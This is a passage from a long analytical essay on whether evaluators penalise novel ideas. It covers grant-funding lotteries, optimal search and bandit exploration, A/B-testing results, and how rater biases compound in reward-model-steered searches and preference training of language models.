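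The reviewers seem to have overrated the AI ideas systematically. Many had assumed that the method would work, and weaknesses such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements became clear only later. Random error in the first ratings is an unlikely explanation, because it would mostly average out over a group of ideas that nobody had picked for their high scores. Six AI ideas had also included evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

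It is less clear that novelty caused the error, because the AI ideas also differed from the human ones in other ways. Their novelty scores fell too, so some may only have sounded original. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model far behind those of late 2026, so the results may not hold for ideas from current systems. Still, the results show that one group of ideas can look more novel than another, get higher scores for it and then turn out no better.

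### A study that could settle the question

A funder could measure the correct discount by accepting some ideas at random and following all of them. Researchers have already run several experiments inside real funding competitions. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) reviews such work at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and concludes that many possible designs remain untried.

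Before any decision, the researchers would record each reviewer's estimates of the project's chance of success, the value of that success, and how well projects of its kind usually do. They would measure each proposal's novelty separately, with a method fixed in advance, so that reviewers' opinions of an idea could not affect the measurement.

The funder would then accept the highest-scoring proposals as usual and hold a lottery among some of the others. The lottery has to include proposals that score well below the cutoff. If reviewers wrongly take 2.67 points off the most novel ideas, as the medical-school experiment might suggest, an idea worth 7 would score only 4.33. With a cutoff of 6, a lottery limited to scores between 5.5 and 6.5 would miss it. Lower-scoring proposals could have a smaller chance of winning, as long as the funder recorded the odds. If the scores are right, the funder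 gives up one point of value for this information each time it accepts a project that scored 5 instead of one that scored 6.

The main comparison would be between novel and familiar projects that had the same score and won the lottery. If both turn out equally well, the discount was correct. If the novel projects do one point better, the discount was one point too large, and if they do worse, it was too small. Spread doesn't distort this comparison as it does the outcome test, because the projects all had the same score and chance decided which went ahead.

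The researchers would also need to follow the rejected proposals. Some would go ahead with other money, and comparing them with the funded ones would show what the funding achieved. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate that an NIH grant leads to only about one extra publication over five years, partly because researchers find other support. Novel projects might have fewer other sources of money, in which case funding them could make a bigger difference even if they were worth no more than familiar ones.

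The people judging the results should not know the original scores, and they should count useful failures as well as successes. They would also have to wait, because some novel papers take nine years or more to show an advantage in citations. In a five-year study, they could mistake slow recognition for low value.

To find out why a discount was wrong, the funder could compare reviewers' stated averages with the true ones. It could also give evaluators more information of the same kind, another method from Bohren and colleagues. In the example at the start of this section, the evaluator required a reading of 8 for novel ideas and 7 for familiar ones. If she had the average of nine independent readings instead of one, w would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. An evaluator who wrongly believes that novel ideas average 4 would then require 6.2 for a novel idea and 6.1 for a familiar one, so the gap would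 almost disappear. One who deliberately sets a higher bar for novel ideas would require 6.7 and 6.1, so about half a point of the gap would remain.

The number of projects needed depends on how much their values vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for both novel and familiar projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point error in the discount at the 5% significance level, the study would need about 140 lottery winners of each kind. If most of the value comes from rare breakthroughs, the standard deviation could be 18, as it is when each project has a 10% chance of being worth 60 points and is otherwise worth nothing. The study would then need about 5,000 of each kind. A single funder could probably detect a large error about ordinary projects, but would struggle to measure the correct discount for ideas whose value depends on a small chance of enormous success.

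## When a wide spread of outcomes is worth paying for

An accurate estimate of an idea's average value is the right guide when someone must choose one idea and accept whatever it turns out to be worth. When people can try many ideas and keep only the best, the disappointing ones matter much less, so ideas with a lower average value but a wider spread of outcomes can be better to try.

### Keeping the best of many

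Suppose the true values of familiar ideas are normally distributed with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while novel ideas have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. A reviewer who knows this would be right to rate the typical novel idea one point lower. Someone who tries several ideas of one kind and keeps the best can expect a value of

average + e × standard deviation,

where e is the expected highest of that many draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

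| Ideas tried | Expected best familiar idea | Expected best novel idea | Test accuracy (r) above which novel ideas win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | None |
| 2 | 5.56 | 5.69 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 8.62 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 7.51 | 11.52 | 0.20 |

If a funder tries ten ideas and keeps the best, the novel ideas are about two points ahead. The one-point discount is still correct for the average idea, but a funder that used it to choose which ten to try would end up with a worse best idea.

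The figures assume that the ideas' values are independent. If the novel ideas had enough in common that their values correlated at 0.5, the best of ten would be worth 7.26 on average, still more than the best familiar idea.

They also assume that someone can tell which idea is best. Real tests are imperfect, so let r be the correlation between test results and true values. An idea whose result is one standard deviation above average has an expected value only r standard deviations above average. The idea with the best result out of ten has an expected value of 5 + 1.54r if the ideas are familiar and 4 + 4.62r if they are novel, so testing novel ideas gives the better expected outcome only if r is greater than about 0.32. With two ideas of each kind instead of ten, the test has to be nearly perfect for novel ideas to come out ahead.

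The square of r is the weight w from the shrinkage formula. In the medical-school experiment, w for a single score was about 0.26, so r was about 0.51. At that accuracy, even one evaluator's score would be enough to make ten novel ideas a better choice than ten familiar ones. But shared misunderstandings inflate that figure, and scores may be less accurate for novel ideas. If r is 0.6 for familiar ideas, the best of ten is worth 5.92, and r for novel ideas would have to be above 0.42 for the best of ten novel ideas to be worth more.

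A wide spread of outcomes matters when the chooser decides which ideas to test. After testing them, she should still shrink each result and take the idea with the highest estimate, without inflating a novel idea's estimate because of its spread.

### Which idea to test first

People often test ideas one at a time and stop when they find a good one. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order in which to test them. In his example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one new process. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, otherwise saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth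 19.7.

The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, better on average and less variable. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. Starting with omega is therefore worth slightly more, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman proved that the best order depends on a single number for each option, which he called its reservation price. Suppose the searcher already has something worth z. The reservation price is the value of z at which she would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to test the new option. If tests take no time, it is the z for which

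cost of the test = average amount by which the option's value exceeds z,

counting the excess as zero when the option is worth less than z. She should test the option with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she has found something worth more than every remaining reservation price.

The searcher can discard a bad result, so it makes no difference how far an option's value falls below z. Better results at the top of the range still count, so a wider spread around the same average raises the reservation price. In the example with normal distributions, if each test costs 0.5 and reveals the true value, the reservation price is about 5.8 for a novel idea and 4.8 for a familiar one. The searcher should test novel ideas until she finds one worth more than 5.8.

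A low chance of success is not an advantage in itself. An option that costs c to test and is worth R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p. If two options have the same expected gain after costs, the searcher should test the less likely one first, because its success would be worth more. But if all successes are worth the same, as when a company needs a product that meets a fixed specification, the searcher should start with the option with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. In that case, an evaluator would be right to put a novel idea later in the queue if it is less likely to work and no cheaper to test.

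### Exploration bonuses

In Weitzman's problem, one test reveals everything about an option. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each choice earns something and provides information for later choices.

Suppose a laboratory has a familiar method that is worth 5 a year. A novel method is equally likely to be worth 2 or 7 a year, and the laboratory will learn which after using it for a year. The novel method's average is 4.5, so a laboratory with only one year left should use the familiar method. A laboratory with ten years left should try the novel one. It can expect 4.5 in the first year. In each later year it can expect 6, the average of 7 and 5, because it will keep the novel method if that is worth 7 and otherwise return to the familiar one. The expected total is 58.5, compared with 50 for the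 familiar method.

An exploration bonus is added to an option's estimated payoff to reflect what could be learned from a trial. In 1979, John Gittins proposed an index that includes the right bonus for a large class of bandit problems. An option's index is the guaranteed payoff per period that would be just as attractive as trying it. If each year counts 10% less than the one before, the novel method has an index of about 6.5, which includes a bonus of about 2 points. If each year counts half as much as the one before, the bonus falls to about 0.8. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) explains how to derive Weitzman's rule from Gittins's result by rewriting the search as a bandit problem.

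The bonus is for uncertainty that a trial can reduce, not for spread itself. If a laboratory knows that a method works 10% of the time, another trial will not improve its estimate, and the method deserves no bonus even though its results vary widely. If nobody knows whether the rate is 5% or 15%, a trial is informative. Ambiguity-averse evaluators would mark this second method down, but a laboratory that can use the information later should rate it higher. The bonus should shrink as evidence accumulates, so an idea with a new combination of keywords may deserve little bonus if researchers have tried many ideas like it.

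### Rare large wins

Some of the best data on trying many ideas come from A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,466 such tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with an average of about 20 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

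Most ideas had almost no effect. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.525%, about 24 times that. People at the company valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a commentary on a later version of the study, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. The researchers estimated that the average idea was slightly harmful, so adopting every idea would have made Bing worse. Testing them was still worthwhile because Bing could reject the bad ones.

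How a company should divide its users among tests depends on how common very large effects are, which the researchers describe with a tail coefficient, α. Far out in the distribution, doubling the size of an effect divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α. That is a factor of 8 when α is 3, but only about 2.2 when α is 1.15, the estimate for Bing's main measure.

A rough argument shows why 3 is the dividing line. The standard error of a test with n users is proportional to 1/√n, so a small test can reliably detect only very large effects. The researchers found that the total value of the effects large enough to detect grows in proportion to n^((α − 1)/2). If α is 2, a test with a quarter of the users is worth half as much, so four small tests are worth twice as much as one large one. If α is 4, the small test is worth only an eighth as much, so four are worth half as much as the large one.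 With thinner tails, it is better to choose a few ideas carefully and test them well.

At Bing, a test with one million users would have provided about 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. The researchers estimated that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%, or 17% in the later version, if the extra ideas were as good as the ones Bing had already tested.

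Bing's own screening gives some support for that assumption. In one part of the company, people rated the quality of new ideas before testing them on users, and dropped the roughly 20% that rated poorly. A preliminary analysis suggested that the ratings predicted later results poorly, so the discarded ideas may have been about as good as the rest. But nobody tested the discarded ideas on users, so they are hard to judge for the same reason that rejected grant proposals are.

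Large wins also change how much to shrink a test result. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain that a company with data like Bing's should shrink modest gains heavily, because most of them are luck, but very large gains only a little. They cite studies that found similar tails in data from Facebook and eBay.

The researchers did not measure novelty, so these results support testing many ideas cheaply more than testing novel ones. A large win could come from a small change to a familiar feature. The researchers also warn against applying the Bing figures to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes, where the distribution may differ.

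### When spread is not worth paying for

Bing can test an idea on users within a week or two and withdraw it if it fails. The case for spread is weaker when tests are expensive. In the example with normal distributions, novel ideas have the higher reservation price only if a test costs less than about 1.4. Above that, the searcher should start with a familiar idea, because she can make fewer attempts and the average matters more. Extra tests also bring diminishing returns. After ten novel ideas, testing an eleventh raises the expected value of the best by only 0.14, so the test isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that.

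Failures can also do irreversible harm. Suppose testing an idea whose value is below zero causes damage equal to the shortfall. Ten novel ideas would then cause an expected 1.27 points of damage, and ten familiar ideas almost none. The novel ideas would still be better overall unless damage counted for more than about 1.6 times as much as an equal benefit. It could easily count for that much in a drug trial where volunteers bear the harm and other people benefit. Weitzman's formula can also include a chance that testing an option causes a disaster and ends the search, which lowers the option's reservation price.

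Some choices allow only one attempt. If the company in Weitzman's example could develop only one process, it should choose alpha. The same reasoning applies to a patient choosing an operation or a city choosing where to build a tunnel, unless they can learn more before committing.

Even when testing is possible, it may not be necessary. Laura Doval, in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied searchers who can accept an option without inspecting it, and found that both the best order and the best time to stop can differ from those in Weitzman's model. This could favor familiar ideas, because a laboratory can use a method that nearly always works without testing it first, while a novel method with a wide spread of outcomes is rarely worth accepting untested.

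A wide spread is also useless if nobody can recognise a good idea after trying it. If r is 0.2, the best-looking of ten novel ideas is worth 4.92 on average, compared with 5.31 for the best-looking familiar one. Early citations could be a similarly weak test, because highly novel papers often take years to become highly cited. A funder that tried many novel projects and kept those with the most citations after two years might drop its best ones.

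### Whether testing is now the scarce resource

AI has made ideas much easier to produce. If testing has not become easier at the same rate, a larger share of ideas will go untested, and the choice of what to test will matter more.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this in a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

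The survey is reasonable evidence that testing has become the main limit for many scientists, but not for science as a whole. Most respondents did not report a growing backlog. The researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and relied on the respondents' own impressions. They did not measure how good the waiting hypotheses were, though Codreanu told Annelies Gamble (2026), for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seemed worth considering. If most are weak, the backlog reflects a shortage of good ideas as much as a shortage of tests.

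The answer also differs by field. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof with little computation and almost no error, so r is close to 1 and the number of attempts can be very large. Marinka Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that systems that generate and score many candidates have improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These conditions are ideal for trying unusual ideas with a small chance of great success. People may still become the bottleneck, since they have to understand the proofs and decide which problems matter.

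In biomedicine, by contrast, Zitnik describes each test as slow, costly and only partially informative. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. It also gives an example of how useful a few tests can be. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's choices worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is a single success that the company chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

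Scarce testing affects long shots most. By the formula R − c/p, each extra point of cost lowers the reservation price by 2 points for an idea with a 50% chance of success and by 10 points for one with a 10% chance. A laboratory with a long queue may therefore be right to favour safer ideas, even if it would try novel ones if tests were plentiful. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Competition for tests could be one reason, but AI may also be more helpful with familiar problems.

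A laboratory could also use cheaper, rougher tests. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Ali Aouad, Jingwei Ji and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025) extended Weitzman's problem to searchers who can pay a smaller fee to learn part of an option's value before deciding whether to pay for a full test. The early award to study Antarctic ice before building a neutrino detector worked much the same way. In the example with normal distributions, suppose a laboratory can afford either two perfect tests or ten rough ones with an r of 0.4. For novel ideas, the expected value is 5.69 with two perfect tests and 5.85 with ten rough ones. For familiar ideas, it is 5.62 with ten rough tests.

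## Would correcting raters improve a search steered by their preferences?

When raters' preferences steer a search, a novelty penalty affects later candidates as well as the one being rated, because the search builds new candidates from the ones it keeps. Removing the penalty could therefore help a great deal, but it could also do harm if the penalty was keeping the search away from candidates that nobody can yet judge well.

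### How the loop works

A typical loop has four steps:

1. A system generates candidates, such as images, answers or designs.
2. People rate the candidates or say which of two they prefer.
3. A reward model learns from these answers to predict how people would judge candidates they haven't seen.
4. The search develops the candidates with the highest predicted scores, and the loop starts again.

Early searches steered by human preferences had no reward model. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let people breed images produced by small neural networks. A user chose the images she liked, the site made random variations of them, and other users could continue from whatever she published. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the variety of the site's images to its lack of a single objective.

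In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead asked people which of two candidates was more like a third. Their system learned from the answers what people regard as different, grouped candidates on that basis and kept the best in each group. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a similar search in which language models give the feedback.

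Newer systems leave more steps to AI. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes reward formulas for an AI driver in a racing game. The system keeps the formulas that best fit the preferences collected so far and trains a driver with each. A second model watches the drivers and compares them in pairs, and a person comments on the best one before the next round. An early preference against an unusual driving style could stop the system from training similar drivers later.

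Chatbot developers use the same kind of loop, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n, has the model write n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### How a penalty compounds

Many of these systems turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If candidates A and B have values a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

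1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)/s)),

where s measures how noisy the choices are. With s = 1, two equally good candidates each win half the time. If raters take one point off the novel one, it wins only 1 ÷ (1 + e) of the time, or about 27%.

Suppose a line of novel candidates has to win five comparisons in a row, each against an equally good familiar rival. Without the penalty, it survives with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. With the penalty, the probability is 0.14%, about 22 times lower. Even for a line that is truly two points better than its rivals at every step, the penalty cuts the chance of survival from 53% to 21%.

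These figures assume that the penalty stays the same at every step, but it may shrink as raters get used to a new style. A large search also has more chances to keep a novel line. Out of 1,000 independent novel lines, one or two would still survive on average, compared with 31 without the penalty.

A reward model can make the problem worse. Noise in raters' judgments gives a novel candidate some chance of winning an individual comparison, but a model trained on many comparisons averages out the noise and keeps the penalty. If the search always picks the higher-scoring candidate, the novel candidate loses to an equally good familiar one every time.

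### Familiar text in preference data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether people who rate chatbot answers favour familiar text. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same question and had the same correctness score. They measured how typical each answer was by the average probability a language model without preference training gave to its words.

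Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a predicted chance of winning 17 or 19 percentage points higher than an answer one standard deviation less typical, depending on the language model used. Four other sets of preferences provide weaker evidence. In these, five language models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time, but the comparison did not control for correctness, and some of the preferences came from AI.

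Of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and a rater would be right to prefer it for that. Someone can also describe a radical proposal in ordinary prose, so a preference for typical wording is not necessarily a preference for familiar ideas. The result is good evidence that preference data favour familiar text, but perhaps only part of that preference is bias.

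*Verbalized Sampling* also shows how such a preference narrows what a model writes. In the usual form of training, the model seeks a high reward but pays a cost, with weight β, for departing from its original behaviour. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the log of an answer's original probability, then among equally good answers the trained model gives each one a probability proportional to

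(original probability)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose four equally good jokes have original probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and α equals β. The exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If a second round of training starts from this model and raters still find the same jokes familiar, the exponent rises to 3 and the probabilities become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Over the two rounds, the rarest joke falls from 10% to 1%, though it is as good as the others.

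Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and preferences are not its only cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small language models through their training and had every version write short stories. Measured with an outside model, the stories became 9% more predictable in one family and 25% in the other after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Training on preferences came next and did not increase either figure, but it did make the stories more familiar to each family's own final model, so it still had some effect. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation training can also leave a model's answers more varied than the examples it learned from.

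### When the raters are AI models

A correction that suits human raters may not suit AI ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers favoured those from models in their own family. Adjusting for the probability the judge assigned to each text reduced this preference by 61%, though something else may make the same texts both more predictable and better.

Yet training does not seem to strengthen models' preference for predictable stories by much. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models which of two stories was better, the best estimates showed that no trained model's preference for the more predictable one increased by even one percentage point. Their data don't rule out an increase of about five points where the stories differed most.

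People may not penalize novelty in grant proposals even where AI models do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian proposals. People were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not.

### The case for correction

More data will not solve the problem, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also reproduces their taste for the familiar.

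Rejecting a candidate can also lose more than the candidate's own value, because good results often come from unlikely ancestors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how one Picbreeder user reached an image of a car through published images of a face, then an eye, then a frog. Someone looking for a car would have had no reason to keep the frog. The paper also cites work in which searches aimed directly at known Picbreeder images failed to reach them.

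Mode collapse does similar harm when a model learns from its own attempts at a problem. *PRISM* (2026) explains that repeated attempts then follow the same few paths, which makes rare but stronger answers harder to find. If every attempt is a variant of one solution, the model can't learn anything about other solutions from the reward.

All this supports correcting the penalty if it is mostly bias. If novel candidates really are one point worse, their lower survival rate reflects their actual value, and the only remaining reason to keep them is what they might lead to.

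### Why comparisons alone can't identify a bias

Comparisons are ambiguous in the same way as decisions to accept or reject. If raters choose a novel candidate only 27% of the time over a familiar one worth 5, the novel candidate may also be worth 5 and wrongly marked down, or it may be worth 4 and judged correctly.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit on learning from preferences. Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, no matter how many comparisons are collected, and a feature that only happens to accompany quality can look the same as one that matters. Identifying a bias requires information from outside the comparisons, such as how candidates performed in use.

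Some searches aim only to please the raters. A person who prefers the familiar joke is not wrong about which joke she likes, so correcting her answer would make the search worse at its task, unless her taste is likely to change. It may change, because psychologists have found that people often come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. A rater's opinion of a drug or a bridge, however, is only a prediction of how well it will work, and it can be wrong.

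### When a penalty protects the search

A reward model has little evidence for scoring a candidate unlike any that people have compared. If it badly overrates a few such candidates, a strong search will find them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimizing too strongly for an imperfect reward model's scores. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they always knew the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. As the selection grew stronger, the true score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

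For best-of-n, the true gain closely followed d(A − Bd), where A and B are constants and d² measures how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is about log n − 1). The gain peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the gain peaked at the best of 19 answers, the best of about 8,100 would, by this formula, be no better than an answer picked at random.

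Such a fall implies something other than ordinary random error, such as a few answers with very inflated scores. Gao and colleagues show that if errors were normally distributed and unrelated to true value, the familiar shrinkage formula would apply, and a higher predicted score would always mean a higher true score on average.

The distance a search can usefully go increases only slowly with the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes that answers have normally distributed values. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so even a search that picked the best of them would gain only roughly in proportion to √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by about 37%. In experiments over that range, with a large reward model in place of people,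 the best true scores fitted this pattern closely. The useful distance from the starting point, measured by the same divergence, grows in proportion to log M.

A novelty penalty in the ratings can limit this distance by accident. Suppose the best familiar candidate deserves its score of 8, while an unfamiliar one deserves 2 but mistakenly scores 8.5. Taking one point off the unfamiliar candidate's score leads the search to choose the familiar one. If the mistaken score were 12, the same penalty wouldn't change the choice. The protection also fails if the reward model learned the penalty from mildly unusual candidates and doesn't apply it to very strange ones.

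An explicit limit seems better than a penalty from raters, because developers can relax the limit as they collect more comparisons, whereas the raters' penalty stays in the data. Also, in the model that Aouad and colleagues use, an answer that nobody has compared has average value, so the search should ignore a high predicted score for it but not score it below average.

Gao and colleagues found that even an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting point made the search stop earlier without improving its results at any given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

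### Counting novelty twice

Many searches already add an exploration bonus for candidates whose evaluation would provide useful information. Correcting raters for penalizing novelty could then count novelty twice, depending on how the developers chose the bonus.

Suppose the information from trying a novel candidate is worth one point, and raters wrongly deduct a point for novelty. Developers who calculated the novelty bonus from the value of information would have set it at 1, so the search still undervalues novel candidates by a point and correcting the ratings is right. Developers who raised the bonus until the search gave good results would probably have ended up near 2, unknowingly cancelling the penalty. If they also correct the ratings, the search will favor a novel candidate over a familiar one worth almost a point more, even after counting the information. They should retune the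 bonus after any correction.

### Adjusting the scores

The most direct remedy is to estimate the penalty and add it back. Developers can do this with old data and without changing how people rate. But they have to know the size of the bias, and the observed penalty is a poor estimate of it. In the medical-school experiment, the observed penalty itself was 0.25 or 2.67 points, depending on the controls.

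Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

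A novelty correction could have a similar side effect. Nonsense is also unlike anything people have seen before, so a search rewarded for unusual results might drift towards it. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite research showing that when a language model samples less probable words, its text becomes more incoherent and only slightly more novel.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all look identical on a fixed set of test cases, even to someone who knows the true value of every case. The differences appear only in the candidates that the search produces after the correction. They reviewed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend running the search with the corrected reward and checking several other features of the results, along with their quality.

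### Asking for value and confidence separately

A rater who gives a novel design a 5 may be sure it is mediocre, or may think it could be worth an 8 but not trust her impression. A test would be much more informative in the second case. If raters report value and confidence separately, the search can use both to set the size of the discount and determine whether to test the design.

In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that companies screening product ideas show evaluators every idea in the same format, without the author's name, and have them judge feasibility and novelty at separate stages. They also suggest asking an AI model to make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. That might prevent some misunderstandings, though they warn that fluent AI writing can raise the score of a bad idea.

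Raters can also receive direct instructions. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people compared images with a written description. They were told to judge only the match, and not to prefer an image for being common, realistic or attractive unless the description required it. Most pairs of raters agreed at least moderately well. No group rated the images without these instructions, so it is unclear whether the instructions reduced the bias.

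Separate questions help most when raters understand a novel candidate but are unsure about it, and don't help when a rater is confidently wrong. The wording of the questions also matters, especially with AI raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that all their models could distinguish a story from the same words in random order when asked which was "better". None of the trained models could do so reliably when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

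### Changing the selection rule

Instead of correcting the ratings, a search can sort candidates into groups and keep the best of each, as Ding and colleagues did. A novel candidate then competes mainly with others of its kind, and a penalty that takes one point off everything in a group doesn't change which member wins. In the earlier example, the novel line's chance of surviving five comparisons with equally good rivals would return to 3.1%, without anyone needing to know the size of the penalty.

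This works only if the groups separate novel candidates from familiar ones. It also makes the search keep something from every group, even groups where every candidate is poor. In text-to-image tests, Ding and colleagues found that their method produced more varied images and that people preferred the results.

Choosing at random some of the time is simpler but less effective. If a random choice replaces the raters' choice in a quarter of comparisons, the novel line wins 33% of all comparisons instead of 27%, and its chance of surviving all five comparisons rises from 0.14% to 0.37%.

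Earle and colleagues tried making some choices at random in a version of Picbreeder where AI models replaced the users. At each step the model saw 15 images and chose which to breed from. When a quarter of these steps were random, the collection became more varied and covered recognisable objects about as well as before. With more randomness it covered them less well, and the images were less sharp. The models also kept returning to the same few images when choosing where to begin, and random choices later in the process barely changed this.

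Giving the models different personalities increased variety further. With 1,000 personalities, the collection scored slightly higher than the human one on variety of subjects. But 10% to 20% of it was noisy patterns that hardly appeared in other runs, and these probably inflated the score. A search that rewards variety can exploit errors in the measure of variety, just as one that rewards quality can exploit a reward model.

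Another option is to make the generator more varied. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for five answers and their probabilities instead of one answer. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, with similar quality according to an AI judge. But it does not help a novel answer get selected if the same reward model chooses among the five.

### Checking rejected candidates

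The remedies discussed so far can reduce a penalty, but they provide no evidence about whether it was a mistake. A search can get that evidence by developing a small random sample of the candidates it would otherwise have dropped, as a funder could by using a lottery.

An automated search is a good place to develop a sample of rejected candidates and see how they turn out, because it may reject thousands a day and can test some of them within minutes. If a system rejects 1,000 candidates in each round and develops 2% of them anyway, it will have 1,000 outcomes after 50 rounds. The sample should include the candidates' descendants where possible, since a candidate like the frog is worth little in itself.

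The results can also improve the reward model. De Freitas and colleagues advise companies to train screening models on how products did after launch, because a model trained on past screening decisions learns the panel's biases. But companies launch only the ideas their panels liked, so the launch data leave out rejected ideas. Results from a random sample of those ideas would supply the missing data.

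### Where each remedy helps

| Remedy | Helps when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the scores | Outcomes have shown how large the bias is | The search shifts to another flaw in the reward model |
| Ask for value and confidence | Raters understand the candidates but doubt their own judgement | Confident mistakes remain |
| Change the selection rule | The size of the bias is unknown and the search can afford to keep weak candidates | Effort goes to poor or meaningless novelty |
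| Check rejected candidates | Outcomes are quick, measurable and safe to observe | Slow successes look like failures |

All four depend on how many points each failure loses. Suppose a correction leads a search to test 100 novel candidates instead of 100 familiar ones that would have gained one point each. Ten of the novel candidates gain 20 points each and the other 90 fail. If failures lose nothing, the correction puts the search 100 points ahead. If each failure loses more than about 1.1 points, the correction leaves the search worse off.

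How much to correct also depends on whether anything besides the reward model checks a candidate before people rely on it. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects a wrong proof however highly the reward model scored it, so a search can correct generously for the novelty penalty and lose only some computing time. A chatbot's answer to a medical question may go straight to a patient, so a reward model's mistake about an unusual answer can do harm before anyone notices. In that case, it is safer to keep the penalty until tests show that it is too large.

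Some failures are hard to reverse even inside a computer. If a system trains its next generator on the candidates it kept, a few bad ones can affect everything that follows. Saving earlier versions and a varied archive makes it possible to go back.

When people supply the candidates, they adapt to what raters reward, which may make a correction harder to undo or harder to make last. Liu and colleagues model a research community in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful reading and quick signals of quality. Each side's choice can reinforce the other's, so the community may settle into either exploration with careful reading or safe papers with quick reviews. In the model, once the second pattern takes hold, a small or brief reform fades, but a larger temporary one can have a lasting effect. The researchers illustrate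 this with invented numbers, so it is a possible mechanism, not a measured effect. If the model is right, a funder that corrected its reviewers for one year might see few new ideas and wrongly conclude that the penalty had never mattered.
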